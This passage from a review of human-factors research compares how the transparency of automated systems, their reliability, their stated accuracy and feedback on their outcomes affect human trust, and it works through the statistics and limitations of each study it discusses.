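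3. **Changes of state.** Trust and workload can change with each building. The chances depend on which armour the robot recommends, whether its last recommendation was right and how much it shows. Akash and colleagues estimated them from 196 people who used each level of transparency for a whole mission. In most situations, the thermal images were the most likely display to turn high trust into low trust.
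4. **Updating the estimate.** The controller combines the chances of a change with the person's latest response, using Bayes' rule. Suppose it puts the chance of high trust at 60% before seeing the response. If the person follows the recommendation, the estimate rises to (0.6 × 0.979) ÷ (0.6 × 0.979 + 0.4 × 0.003), or 99.8%. If they reject it, the estimate falls to about 3%.
5. **Costs.** When the robot recommends light armour, there is a 30% chance of gunmen. Following the advice costs 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 23 = 9 seconds on average, while wearing heavy armour costs 7. When the robot recommends heavy armour, following the advice costs 7 seconds and rejecting it costs 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 23 = 17. The controller therefore benefits from less trust in light-armour recommendations and more trust in heavy-armour ones. It adds the time people take to decide, with a weight that the designer sets.
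6. **Choosing a display.** For each level of transparency, the controller estimates the total cost of this building and later ones, counting later ones slightly less. It picks the level with the lowest expected cost. To keep the calculation manageable, it assumes that the hidden states will become known after the next step.

When decisions and speed had equal weight, the controller mostly chose medium transparency and never showed the images, because they slowed people down. When decisions had a weight of 91% or 95%, it showed the images if it estimated that trust was almost certainly high, to stop people from following the robot too readily.

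Akash and colleagues tested these policies on another 197 people. Always showing the images led to the best decisions and the slowest responses. The adaptive policies fell between constant low and constant high transparency on both measures. The policy that gave decisions a 91% weight led to better decisions than constant medium transparency, but slower responses. Designers can therefore use the controller to trade accuracy against speed, but the experiment does not show that adapting the display improves both. The researchers had fitted the model to people whose display stayed the same throughout a mission, so it could not account for any confusion caused by sudden changes.

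The controller's estimate of trust is very close to a measure of reliance. Akash and colleagues did not ask people how much they trusted the robot, and after a person accepts a single recommendation, the controller's estimated probability that trust is high rises to almost 1. Someone who always wears heavy armour out of caution, whatever the robot recommends, would seem to gain and lose trust from one building to the next.

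The model also assumes that the chance of following a recommendation depends on a person's trust, not on whether that recommendation is right. It can represent someone who trusts light-armour recommendations less in general, but not someone who rejects a single one because a thermal image shows a gunman. Spotting such errors could explain why the images led to the best decisions. Someone who always wore heavy armour would spend 7 seconds searching each building, while someone who read the images perfectly would average 5 by wearing light armour in the empty half of the buildings and heavy armour in the rest. A controller designed to help people catch errors might show the images when the robot's sensor reading is close to its threshold for detecting gunmen, where its recommendation is probably least certain.

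## Transparency compared with reliability

A designer with a limited budget may have to choose between telling users more about a system and making the system work better. Only experiments that varied both factors at once allow a direct comparison. Experiments on transparency alone cannot settle the choice, and comparing one of them with a separate experiment on reliability helps little because the tasks, participants and questionnaires differ.

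These experiments use a factorial design, which pairs every level of one factor with every level of the other. Two levels of reliability and two displays make four conditions. Suppose the average trust score in each condition, out of 100, is as follows.

| | Plain display | Detailed display |
|---|---|---|
| **65% reliable aid** | 40 | 50 |
| **90% reliable aid** | 60 | 70 |

Higher reliability raises trust by 20 points with either display, and the detailed display raises it by 10 points with either aid, so reliability has the larger effect. If trust with the better aid and the detailed display were 60 instead of 70, the detailed display would add 10 points with the worse aid and nothing with the better one. Its average effect would be 5 points, which doesn't match its effect with either aid, so researchers have to look for an interaction before they rank the factors.

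Experimenters can give each person a single condition or several. A factor may have a clearer effect on ratings if each person experiences both levels of it, for example by using both displays, because they can then compare the two.

### Two versions of the Recommender

Gegoff and colleagues assigned each participant a Recommender with either 65% or 90% reliability and either medium or high transparency. The medium-transparency display marked which vehicle the Recommender rated better on each factor and showed its final scores as bars. The high-transparency display also showed which hazards the Recommender had counted and how much it had added or subtracted for each. Participants practised on 20 missions without the Recommender and then completed 120 with it. After each mission, they learned whether its plan and its information had been right. At the end, they rated their trust on six statements.

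The table shows the average for each level of the two factors. Effect sizes are in partial eta squared, and a dash means no clear difference.

| Measure | 65% reliable | 90% reliable | Effect of reliability | Medium transparency | High transparency | Effect of transparency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 5) | 2.30 | 3.14 | 0.26 | – | – | – |
| Usability (0 to 100) | 56.3 | 68.7 | 0.15 | 60.3 | 64.8 | 0.02 |
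| Hit rate | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.13 |
| Time for a correct decision | 17.2 s | 14.3 s | 0.07 | 18.0 s | 13.5 s | 0.15 |
| Workload (0 to 100) | – | – | – | 57.6 | 53.0 | 0.02 |

The Recommender's reliability, or how often it was right, had a large effect on trust, while the transparency of its display had no detectable effect. The two factors did not interact, so people trusted the more reliable Recommender more with both displays. But transparency mattered at least as much as reliability for how well people used the Recommender. The two had about equal effects on the hit rate, and transparency did more to speed up decisions.

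Differences between the missions do not explain these results. Ninety of the 120 missions were identical at both levels of reliability, and analysing only those gave the same effects or stronger ones.

High transparency also removed the gap in hit rate between the two Recommenders. This suggests less disuse of the less reliable Recommender, although people may also have been better at judging its information.

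Transparency did not prevent misuse. With the fuller display, people rejected 76% of the less reliable Recommender's wrong plans, but only 65% of the more reliable one's (d = 0.43). The fuller display probably did not cause this difference, because people with the medium display rejected a similar share of the more reliable Recommender's wrong plans (67%). Gegoff and colleagues suggest that people check an aid less when it is nearly always right, so they did not examine the extra information closely. The researchers did not track where people looked, so people may instead have read the information without understanding it.

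The evidence for this drop from 76% to 65% is fairly weak. It comes from a comparison the researchers planned in advance, but their overall analysis found no significant effect of reliability or transparency on correct rejections, and no significant interaction between the two. The 90% reliable Recommender also made at most 12 errors in 120 missions, so each person had few wrong plans to reject.

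### Experiments in which transparency also raised trust

In an experiment by Hussein and colleagues (2020), people worked with a simulated swarm of uncrewed vehicles that was 70% or 90% reliable, with or without transparency. According to Gegoff and colleagues' summary, higher reliability and transparency each raised trust, and neither changed the effect of the other. Higher reliability led people to accept more of the right advice, but also to check less and accept more of the wrong advice. Transparency made people's use of the advice more accurate.

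Transparency and reliability had almost equal effects on trust in an experiment reported in *Using fNIRS to Identify Transparency- and Reliability-Sensitive Markers of Trust* (Eloy, Doherty and colleagues, 2022). Nineteen pairs of students worked with a simulated AI agent to place pins representing crime prevention resources on a map of Denver, and earned money for the crimes they "caught". In each of eight rounds, the agent placed 12 pins, which the students could move. With high transparency, the agent gave a reason for each pin and showed whether its certainty was high or medium. With low transparency, it gave no reasons and listed its certainty as "unknown".

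Low transparency reduced trust in the agent by 0.30 points and low reliability reduced it by 0.31, with a standard error of 0.08 for each. Neither factor significantly changed how many of the agent's pins people moved. Low transparency also reduced people's trust in their human partner by 0.13 points, although the experiment did not manipulate the partner's behaviour. Some of the effect on trust in the agent may therefore reflect a general dislike of working in a team that shares less information.

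*Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use* (Short, 2026) showed that the answer can depend on when researchers ask about trust. In two experiments, 208 and 163 students decided whether to close a school. The rule was to close it if at least 6 inches of snow fell. Each student received ten forecasts from each of two fictional weather services. One service gave only a predicted snow depth, while the other also showed raw data on temperature, humidity, air pressure and the storm's path. Both services pointed to the right decision 70% of the time for half of the students and 90% of the time for the rest.

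In the experiment with 208 students, the raw data always agreed with the forecast, even when the forecast was wrong, so nobody could use the data to spot an error. In the experiment with 163 students, the data agreed with the actual snowfall, so someone who understood the data could notice that a forecast was likely to be wrong.

Students rated their trust on a six-point scale before each decision, after learning how much snow had fallen, and after each set of ten forecasts. The table shows the estimated rise in trust from each factor.

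| Raw data agreed with | When students rated trust | Rise from raw data | Rise from higher reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The forecast | Before each decision | 0.39 | No clear effect |
| The forecast | After ten forecasts | No clear effect | 0.35 |
| The actual snowfall | Before each decision | 0.62 | 0.22 |
| The actual snowfall | After ten forecasts | 0.45 | 0.84 |

Transparency had a larger effect than reliability during the task, but a smaller one in the final ratings, probably because students had to learn how reliable a service was from its mistakes. A 90% reliable service made one consequential error in ten forecasts, while a 70% reliable service made three. Early ratings could not reflect later errors, whereas the raw data were visible from the first forecast.

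In both experiments, higher reliability made students' decisions more accurate, but raw data did not. Students made fewer correct decisions when the data merely agreed with the forecast. When the data could expose errors, they followed the forecast less often but were no more accurate, and several said the data confused them. Even so, about 78% of students in the larger experiment preferred the service with raw data, and 55% thought it was more accurate, although the two services were equally accurate.

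### Experiments with no clear effect of transparency on trust

Wright and colleagues (2020) had people monitor a simulated team of soldiers accompanied by a robot that was 67% or 100% reliable. Gegoff and colleagues report that the study's only significant finding was that higher reliability raised trust. The study is probably the research behind the Army Research Laboratory's article on reliability and reasoning.

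*Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust* (Taylor, Wang and Jeon, 2023) tested the effects of reliability and transparency in a driving simulator. A small robot told 30 drivers what was happening on the road and asked them to take control of a self-driving car in situations such as fog or roadworks. The robot was always accurate for half of the drivers, while one of every three pieces of information it gave the other half was false. Each driver had one drive with a robot that gave its reasons immediately and another with a robot that gave them only on request. Neither reliability nor transparency significantly affected how drivers rated their trust.

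On the standard twelve-item questionnaire, partial eta squared was 0.07 for reliability and 0.01 for transparency. With only 15 drivers at each level of reliability, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Drivers also seem to have noticed the false information less than expected. Their agreement that the system was accurate averaged 4.9 out of 7 with the less accurate robot and 5.7 with the accurate one.

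The "behavioral trust" in the title means complying with requests to take over. When the robot gave reasons only on request, drivers complied less often if its information was less accurate. But drivers refused only nine of 240 requests in the whole experiment, so this finding rests on very few events. Reliability had a clearer effect on speed. Drivers took over in 1.54 seconds with the accurate robot and 2.45 seconds with the less accurate one. All drivers started with the robot that gave immediate reasons, so practice could have affected the comparison between the two ways of giving reasons.

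In *Working with Industrial Cobots*, Kluy and Roesler (2021) ran an online experiment in which 124 people watched videos of robots built to work alongside factory staff. They varied transparency (how much information people received) and reliability (how often the robot made errors). Transparency made the robots seem safer and more intelligent. This is only indirect evidence about trust, because people can see a robot as safer and more intelligent without trusting it more.

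### When the effect of one factor depends on the other

A more transparent display can make people trust an unreliable system less. In Kaltenbach and Dolgov (2017), *On the Dual Nature of Transparency and Reliability*, people ran a simulated coffee factory that was 65% or 95% reliable. Its display gave one or several lines of information about what the system was doing. On the positive items of a trust questionnaire, low reliability reduced trust only when the display had several lines. The researchers suggested that people who saw a single line did not understand the system's history, and that its mistakes took little to correct.

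Short's experiment with informative raw data produced an interaction in the opposite direction. Short reports that the raw data benefited final trust only at the lower level of reliability, which fits the estimated increases of 0.45 points for the 70% reliable services and about 0.03 for the 90% reliable ones. Short presents this as consistent with Gegoff and colleagues' results, but they found an interaction in the hit rate and none in trust.

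The coffee factory and the snow forecasts may have given opposite results because people learned about errors in different ways. In the coffee factory, the fuller display may have been the main way to find out how often the system went wrong. The students deciding about snow learned the outcome after every decision, whichever display they had, so the raw data added less to what they knew about a service's reliability. The data could still help them make sense of its mistakes. This explanation also fits the lack of an interaction on trust with the Recommender, whose users received feedback after every mission. No experiment has tested the explanation directly, and the coffee factory differed from the other tasks in many ways.

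In *Evaluating Effects of User Experience and System Transparency on Trust in Automation*, Yang, Unhelkar and colleagues (2017) studied how trust changes as people gain experience with a system. They found that more transparency may reduce the "cry wolf" effect, in which people start to reject a system after repeated false alarms. They also argued that average trust over the whole session is a better measure than a single rating at the end, a choice that would have reversed the ranking in Short's experiments.

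*Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020), which appears to reanalyse the same experiment, gives the reliability levels as 70%, 80% and 90%. People steered four simulated drones while checking their images for threats, and could view only one task at a time. They rated their trust after each of 100 trials. The paper used data from 39 people whose alerts showed only whether there was a threat. For most of them, a failure changed trust more than a success did, although four reported almost no trust throughout.

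When a system is highly reliable, stating its confidence might even make people perform worse. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, asked 18 graduate students to look for weapons and other forbidden items in X-ray images of bags. Software gave them advice that was 70%, 80% or 90% reliable, with six students at each level. A simple alarm had two messages, "Danger" and "Safe". A graded alarm added "Warning" and "Possible safe" for when the software was less confident.

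Zhou measured how well people distinguished dangerous bags from safe ones, using a score called d′, which is zero for guessing. When the software was 90% reliable, they scored significantly lower with the graded alarm than with the simple one. Their average with the graded alarm was 1.87, below the 2.56 the software would have scored alone. At 70% and 80% reliability, scores with the two alarms did not differ significantly.

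The graded messages were informative, so an ideal user should not have performed worse with them. Under Zhou's settings at 90% reliability, 24 of every 27 bags marked "Danger" contained a forbidden item, but only three of every seven marked "Warning" did. Perhaps the less confident messages led students to doubt good advice, but with six students in a group, one or two poor performances could also have produced the result. Zhou compared trust between alarms at each level of reliability and found only one significant difference among the five aspects of trust. This design provides little evidence about whether transparency or reliability matters more for trust.

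Other experiments conflict on how transparency and reliability interact. Taylor and colleagues cite a target-recognition experiment in which high transparency led to the best performance with a reliable assistant and the worst with an unreliable one. They cite another experiment in which transparency made up for low reliability. The effect of transparency evidently depends on more than the system's reliability.

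The next table brings together the experiments that reported how both factors affected trust.

| Experiment | Reliability | Lower transparency | Higher transparency | Effect of reliability on trust | Effect of transparency on trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gegoff and colleagues | 65% or 90% | Ratings of vehicles and final scores | How the scores were calculated | Large rise | None detected |
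| Hussein and colleagues | 70% or 90% | No transparency | Transparency | Rise | Rise |
| Wright and colleagues | 67% or 100% | No transparency | Transparency | Rise | None detected |
| Eloy and colleagues | Mostly medium or mostly high certainty | Pins without reasons | Reasons and certainty | Rise | Similar rise |
| Taylor and colleagues | 67% or 100% | Reasons on request | Immediate reasons | None detected | None detected |
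| Kaltenbach and Dolgov | 65% or 95% | One line | Several lines | Rise with several lines only | Fall at low reliability |
| Short, data agreed with forecast | 70% or 90% | Forecast only | Raw data | Rise in final ratings | Rise during the task only |
| Short, data agreed with snowfall | 70% or 90% | Forecast only | Raw data | Rise | Rise, smaller in final ratings |

Higher reliability raised trust in most of these experiments. Transparency did so in about half, and its effect varied more.

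### Is the comparison fair?

These results favour reliability, but the ranking depends partly on how widely each factor was varied. Reliability is measured in percentage points, but transparency has no natural unit, so nobody can say whether adding a bar chart is a larger or smaller change than adding 25 points of reliability.

The Recommender experiment shows how much the range matters. For a factor with two levels, partial eta squared can be calculated from the test statistic F, which compares the variation between conditions with the variation among people in the same condition:

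partial eta squared = F ÷ (F + error degrees of freedom)

The effect size for reliability on trust is 65.5 ÷ (65.5 + 189), or 0.26, where 65.5 is F and 189 is the error degrees of freedom, which depend mainly on the number of participants. F rises with the square of the difference in average trust. If trust changes at a constant rate with reliability and everything else stays the same, setting the two Recommenders 12.5 points apart instead of 25 would have halved the difference in trust and cut F to a quarter, giving an effect size of 0.08. A gap of 5 points would have given 0.01. By the usual conventions, these three effects are large, medium and small.

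Trust may not change evenly with reliability, so the position of the range matters as well as its width. *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* describes trust as a running balance of successes and failures. Each success adds a weight s to one side and each failure adds a weight f to the other. After many trials with a system of reliability r, predicted trust settles at

rs ÷ (rs + (1 − r)f)

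With the paper's example weights (s = 20 and f = 50), predicted trust is 0.48 at 70% reliability, 0.62 at 80%, 0.78 at 90% and 1 at 100%, so each ten-point step adds more trust than the one before. The predicted difference in trust is 0.55 between 67% and 100% reliability but 0.30 between 70% and 90%, so an experiment that used the wider range would give reliability a larger advantage. These figures are only illustrative, and Taylor and colleagues found no clear effect on trust even with the wider range.

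Studies often test a narrow range of transparency. Gegoff and colleagues left out a low-transparency group because such displays had consistently led to poor results in earlier research. This was sensible for studying good displays, but it meant that everyone in their experiment could see a good deal about the Recommender's assessment. They found that the extra calculations did not raise trust, but they did not test how much people would have trusted a bare recommendation. Taylor and colleagues also had no group without access to reasons, because drivers could always ask for more.

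Experiments were more likely to find an effect when the comparison group was given less information. Transparency raised trust when the alternative was an agent that gave no reasons, a forecast without data, or a swarm without transparency, although in one of Short's experiments the rise had disappeared by the final rating. Wright and colleagues' experiment, which Short describes as comparing transparency with none, is an exception. The overall pattern agrees with the results of the experiments that varied transparency alone.

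Transparency and reliability are also hard to separate. In Eloy and colleagues' study, the reliable agent was highly certain about nine of its 12 pins, while the unreliable one was highly certain about only three. With high transparency, people could read these levels of certainty on the screen, so the display gave them information about the agent's reliability as well as its reasons. If people had learned about reliability mainly from the display, reliability should have affected trust more with high transparency than with low, but there was no significant interaction. People may have learned enough about reliability from the score after each round.

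Experimenters also often make reliability unusually easy to notice. Gegoff and colleagues told one group that the Recommender was "highly reliable" and the other that it was "only reasonably reliable", then gave both groups feedback after every mission. Part of the difference in trust may come from what the groups were told. Outside the laboratory, people who accept a recommendation may never learn whether it was right, and a difference in reliability that they cannot see is unlikely to affect their trust.

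The way experimenters assign conditions can favour transparency instead. In both of Short's experiments, each student used both displays but experienced only one level of reliability. Students could therefore compare a service that showed its data with one that did not, but not a 70% reliable service with a 90% reliable one. Gegoff and colleagues gave each person only one level of each factor, so their comparison is more even in this respect.

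Designers could avoid some of these problems by asking how much extra reliability would have the same effect as a display for a particular purpose. In the Recommender experiment, the fuller display raised the average hit rate by 0.06, while 25 more points of reliability raised it by 0.05. The display therefore helped people use right advice about as much as the extra reliability did, but its effect on trust was tiny by comparison. In Short's experiment, informative raw data raised final trust in the 70% reliable services by about half as much as 20 more points of reliability did, but did not make decisions more accurate. A designer who looked only at trust ratings would choose Short's display, despite having good reason to choose the Recommender's for better decisions.

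## Transparency compared with stated accuracy and observed success

Unlike experimenters, users usually don't know exactly how reliable a system is. They learn about its performance from a stated figure, such as "90% accurate", or from the results they see while using it. Several experiments, mostly with simple machine learning models, make it possible to compare explanations with both of these sources.

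### Stated accuracy and accuracy in use

Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) tested what happens when a model's stated accuracy differs from its results in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*. In their first experiment, 1,994 people in the United States predicted whether speed daters would want to see their dates again. For each of 40 cases, they made a prediction, saw a model's prediction and could then change their own. Some people read that the model had been 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% accurate on earlier data, and others received no figure. Everyone saw the same model predictions, 80% of which were right. Halfway through, people saw how often they and the model had been right.

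The table shows how much the stated figure affected trust before and after this screen. The effect sizes are in eta squared, the share of all the variation in scores that the figure explains.

| Measure | Before the results screen | After it |
|---|---|---|
| How often final answers matched the model's | 0.036 | 0.007 |
| How often people switched to the model's answer after disagreeing | 0.061 | 0.014 |
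| Trust rating from 1 to 10 | 0.049 | 0.008 |

Seeing the results once reduced the effect of the stated accuracy by about four fifths, even though people were reminded of the stated accuracy with every prediction. The behavioural measures are better evidence of this than the trust ratings, because people gave their ratings for both halves at the end and may have misremembered how they felt at first.

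In a second experiment, with 757 people, those who saw the model get every case right in the first half still trusted it more if its stated accuracy was 90% than if it was 60%. Among those who saw it get only 55% right, the stated figure no longer made a clear difference. In the third experiment, with 1,042 people, the model got 55%, 80% or 100% of the first 20 cases right, then made the same predictions for everyone in the last 20. People followed its predictions more often in the last 20 cases if it had done better in the first 20, whether its stated accuracy was 50% or 90%. The stated figure also affected their trust.

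People seem to have compared the model's score with their own more than with its stated accuracy. In the first experiment, they agreed with the model more often after seeing the results screen, even if they had read that it was 95% accurate and then learned that it had scored 80%. Only 3.4% of people had done at least as well as the model, so nearly everyone saw that it had scored higher than they had. But when a model with a stated accuracy of 90% got only 55% right, even people who had scored lower did not trust it significantly more afterward.

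Understating a system's reliability may distort people's judgement of it for longer than overstating it. Barg-Walkow and Rogers, in *The Effect of Incorrect Reliability Information on Expectations, Perceptions, and Use*, told people that a 75% reliable system was 90%, 75% or 60% reliable. People who heard the high figure soon corrected their estimates, but those who heard the low one continued to underrate the system over several days. This may be because people notice failures more easily than successes. Despite this, the groups differed little in how much they used the system.

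Any accuracy figure, even a low one, may also reassure people. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018), people tried to spot deceptive reviews with a model's help. Stating the model's accuracy raised trust in its predictions even when the stated figure was only 50%, which is no better than chance. Restating the figure as a frequency removed almost all of this effect, so people had probably not thought about what 50% meant. The result may not generalize, because guidelines and an accuracy statement did not significantly raise trust in a later experiment on the same kind of task, *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020).

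Lai and Tan also found that people who saw the model's predictions with explanations were about as accurate as people who saw them with a statement of the model's high accuracy. This result concerns task performance, not trust in the model. In *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) found that stated accuracy, observed accuracy and the model's confidence all affected trust, but confidence had the smallest effect.

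### When people can check the answers themselves

People can also judge a system's accuracy without a figure or feedback if they know enough to check its answers. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI* (Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert, 2019) used such a task to compare how accuracy and explanations affect trust. Participants first decided whether 15 tweets were offensive, then classified the same tweets with the help of a program that was 97%, 76% or 3% accurate. In each tweet, some people saw highlights on the four words that had most influenced the program, some saw highlights on four random words, and others saw no highlights. The analysis covered 286 people.

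Accuracy affected trust more than explanations did. Highlighting the influential words did not lead people to trust the worst program. It did not change trust in the 76% accurate program, but highlighting random words reduced that trust. Both kinds of highlighting lowered trust in the best program. Four highlighted words may have made its method look crude, even though it was almost always right.

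This comparison strongly favours accuracy, because a program that is wrong 97% of the time is far worse than guessing, and few real products would differ from their rivals by 94 percentage points in accuracy. Each of the nine conditions also had only about 32 people. The researchers found that trust ratings and behaviour did not always agree, but their behavioural measure was weak for the best program. It counted how often people switched from a right answer to the program's wrong one, and this program made at most about one mistake in 15 tweets.

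Explanations may increase trust more when the system also performs well. Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2023), in *It Seems Smart, but It Acts Stupid*, varied a model's accuracy and explanation style in a series of legal decisions. Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2021) report in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* that human-like explanations had no effect on trust by themselves but increased trust in the more accurate model.

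A 2026 experiment on hiring also found that accuracy affected trust, and that explanations could make errors harder to resist. In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues asked 218 people to rate how well six applicants suited a job. Participants saw each applicant's CV and an algorithm's suitability score, which was accurate for three applicants and 40% too low for the other three. Half the participants also saw a bar chart of how five factors, such as grades and language skills, affected each score.

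Trust was 0.44 points higher on a five-point scale when the scores were accurate. People received no feedback on outcomes, so they could notice errors only by comparing the scores with the CVs. Hunsicker and colleagues found that how closely the scores matched people's expectations could account for the whole difference in trust. This is limited evidence about the cause, because people rated expectedness and trust together, with one question for each.

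When the scores were wrong, people who saw the bar charts stayed closer to them than people who didn't, even though the charts could have helped them spot the errors. In one chart, an applicant's grades counted heavily against them, although the CV showed that the grades were above average. The charts also made people feel that they understood the algorithm better, raising the average rating from 2.58 to 3.04 out of 5.

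### Explanations compared with feedback on outcomes

Ahn and colleagues compared explanations with observed success most directly. Their two experiments, with 800 and 711 people, also used speed dating. People first estimated how likely each of 12 couples, including two for practice at the start, was to want a second date. They then went through the couples again with estimates from a model that was about 79% accurate, and could revise their own.

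Some people saw a bar chart of the factors that mattered most to the model overall, others saw a chart of the factors behind each estimate, and the rest saw no explanation. Half of each group also learned the outcome after every couple. The researchers measured trust by how far people moved towards the model's estimate (the weight of advice), which strictly measures reliance. The table shows how much each addition raised the weight of advice, in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

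| Addition | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback on outcomes | 0.30 (0.16 to 0.44) | 0.27 (0.10 to 0.44) |
| Explanation of the model overall | 0.15 (0.01 to 0.29) | 0.09 (−0.08 to 0.26) |
| Explanation of each estimate | 0.13 (0.00 to 0.27) | 0.14 (−0.03 to 0.30) |

Feedback had about twice the effect of explanations and was the only addition with a clear effect in both experiments, but the intervals overlap, so the true gap could be quite small. Explanations may also have an effect. When Ahn and colleagues combined the experiments and applied their preregistered rule for excluding cases, explaining each estimate raised the weight of advice by 0.08 and feedback raised it by 0.19. Both effects were statistically significant.

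Some of the increase in weight of advice from feedback may not have been trust. If someone first says 40%, sees the model's 60% and settles on 70%, the weight of advice is 1.5, which counts as more trust than adopting the model's estimate exactly. Feedback raised the share of cases in which people overshot the model's estimate in this way from 8% to 21%. Each couple either wanted a second date or did not, so people may have learned that more extreme estimates often scored better. Feedback also raised the share of cases in which people moved away from the model's estimate, from 3% to 7%.

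These extreme responses help to explain why feedback improved people's estimates less than it increased their reliance on the model. Feedback significantly reduced average error in the first experiment but not in the second, and explanations had no clear effect on accuracy in either. After following the model had made an estimate worse, people with feedback gave its next estimate less weight. Yet the model was usually more accurate than they were, and one bad result was weak evidence about how accurate it would be for the next couple.

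### Why outcomes may affect trust more than reasons

The simplest explanation is that an outcome shows people whether a system was right, while people given a reason must still judge whether the method is likely to work. In the speed-dating task, someone who learned that the couple wanted a second date could simply compare that with the model's prediction, but someone who learned that the model gave a lot of weight to shared interests had to decide whether that was a good way to predict second dates.

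Ahn and colleagues suggest that people apply different standards to machines and humans, citing a finding by Hidalgo and colleagues that people judge each other by intentions but machines by outcomes. They also note that explanations produced by different methods often conflict with each other or with what people know. But difficulty understanding the charts probably did not cause their own results, because people in every condition rated the system as fairly easy to understand.

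People may also give explanations little attention. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports that participants do not always consider them in detail. Outcomes, by contrast, are quick to read and often affect pay. In Ahn and colleagues' experiments, people could earn up to $5 for accurate estimates, so they had a reason to care about the results.

People also learn about their own performance from feedback. The results screen in Ahn and colleagues' first experiment showed the person's score next to the model's. People who kept seeing that the model had done better had reason to rely on it more, even if their opinion of it had not changed. Researchers could separate these effects by showing one group only the model's results and another group both sets of results. If trust rose much more in the second group, people's doubts about their own ability would be an important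 part of the effect.

Feedback would probably have lowered trust if the model had performed badly, since Yin and colleagues found that people followed a model less after poor results than after good ones. Designers therefore cannot count on feedback to raise trust, but it has the advantage of moving trust up or down with the system's actual performance.

### The limits of a track record

The systems in these experiments made one prediction at a time, and people could see dozens of results in a short session. An AI agent that spends an hour writing software produces a single result, and the user may have to test the software to find out whether it works. An agent's track record therefore builds up slowly, and the user may misread it.

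Even a perfect record is weak evidence that failures are rare. Suppose an agent handles refunds for a shop and makes no mistakes in its first 50. If it fails with probability p on each refund, independently of the others, the chance of a perfect record is (1 − p)^50. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)^50 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) = 0.058

An agent that fails on almost 6% of refunds has about a 1 in 20 chance of handling 50 without a mistake, but would average 58 mistakes in the next 1,000. Dividing 3 by the number of tasks gives roughly the failure rate that leaves a 1 in 20 chance of a perfect record, which is 6% for 50 tasks.

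| Tasks without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Observed success is therefore a poor way to compare two good systems. If one agent fails on 0.1% of tasks and another on 1%, there is a 58% chance that both will complete their first 50 without a failure. Their users would have no evidence for trusting one more than the other, although one fails ten times as often. That difference could matter a great deal if failures are serious.

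Small samples can also mislead people about systems that fail often. A model with 80% accuracy has about a 96% chance of getting between 13 and 19 of 20 cases right, which is an observed accuracy of 65% to 95%. Yin and colleagues advise designers to make this uncertainty clear, so that people don't lose trust in an accurate model because of a few early errors.

The calculation for the refund agent also assumes that the shop notices every mistake. If it notices only half of them, the upper bound doubles to almost 12%. Customers will probably complain about a refund that is too small, but few will report one that is too large.

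Outcomes may also arrive too late to guide trust, or never arrive. A recruiter may need a year to learn whether a hire was a good choice, and will rarely learn how a rejected applicant would have done. The recruiter will therefore see the algorithm's wrong acceptances but hardly any of its wrong rejections. Ahn and colleagues cite research by Lu and Yin showing that people with little feedback often judge a model by how much it agrees with them. This can work when people know the subject well, but it also leads them to rate a system more highly when it shares their mistakes.

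A record can also become irrelevant when conditions change. Suppose the refund agent fails on 1% of ordinary refunds and 30% of foreign-currency refunds. If 2% of refunds involve a foreign currency, its overall failure rate is about 1.6%. If the shop expands abroad and that share rises to 20%, the failure rate becomes 6.8%, although the agent has not changed. A software update could also change the failure rate, even if the mix of refunds stays the same.

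Explanations could be more useful than a track record in these situations. A manager who learns that the agent uses exchange rates from the previous month can expect errors in foreign refunds before the agent handles one. The speed-dating experiments could not detect this benefit, because people judged the same kind of case throughout. A better test would give people experience with one kind of task, explain the system's method to half of them, and then introduce a kind of task the method handles badly. If the explanation helps, that half should become more cautious before they see the system fail.

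## What pooled studies show about relative size

Experiments have produced different results on whether transparency or performance increases trust more, partly because each one tests a particular display, machine and group of people. A meta-analysis combines many studies into an average effect, usually giving larger studies more weight. If the effects are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 in experiments with 50, 100 and 350 people, the simple average is 0.4, but the average weighted by number of people is 0.28.

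The average is easier to interpret when the studies agree. Meta-analysts often report I squared, which estimates the share of variation between results that comes from real differences between studies instead of chance, and they treat 75% as high. When I squared is that high, they normally use a random-effects model, which assumes that the true effect differs from study to study and estimates its average.

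### Robots, automation and AI

Hancock, Billings and colleagues (2011), in *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, pooled experiments from 11 papers and correlations from 10. They grouped the influences on trust by whether they came from the robot, the person or the environment, which included the task and the team. They divided the robot's influence into performance, such as reliability and false alarms, and other attributes, such as personality and resemblance to a human. The number of studies behind each figure is in brackets.

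| Influence on trust | Experiments (Cohen's d) | Correlations (r) |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's performance | 0.71 (2) | 0.34 (5) |
| Robot's other attributes | 0.47 (8) | 0.03 (5) |
| Environment | 0.47 (5) | 0.11 (4) |
| Person | −0.02 (2) | 0.09 (7) |

Performance had the largest effect by both measures, but the experimental figure comes from only two studies, with effects of 0.71 and 0.74. Their close agreement is encouraging, but two studies are too few to show how much the effect varies between robots and tasks. The lead over other attributes is also uncertain. If the 554 people in the two studies were split into equal groups, sampling error alone would give a 95% interval of about 0.54 to 0.88 for performance, which overlaps the interval of 0.28 to 0.65 for attributes.

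Hancock and colleagues gave no separate figure for transparency, which was not among the search terms they listed. They found that performance mattered more for trust than a robot's personality or appearance, but they could not compare it with transparency. They also excluded studies of decision aids, so a study of an aid like the Recommender would not have qualified.

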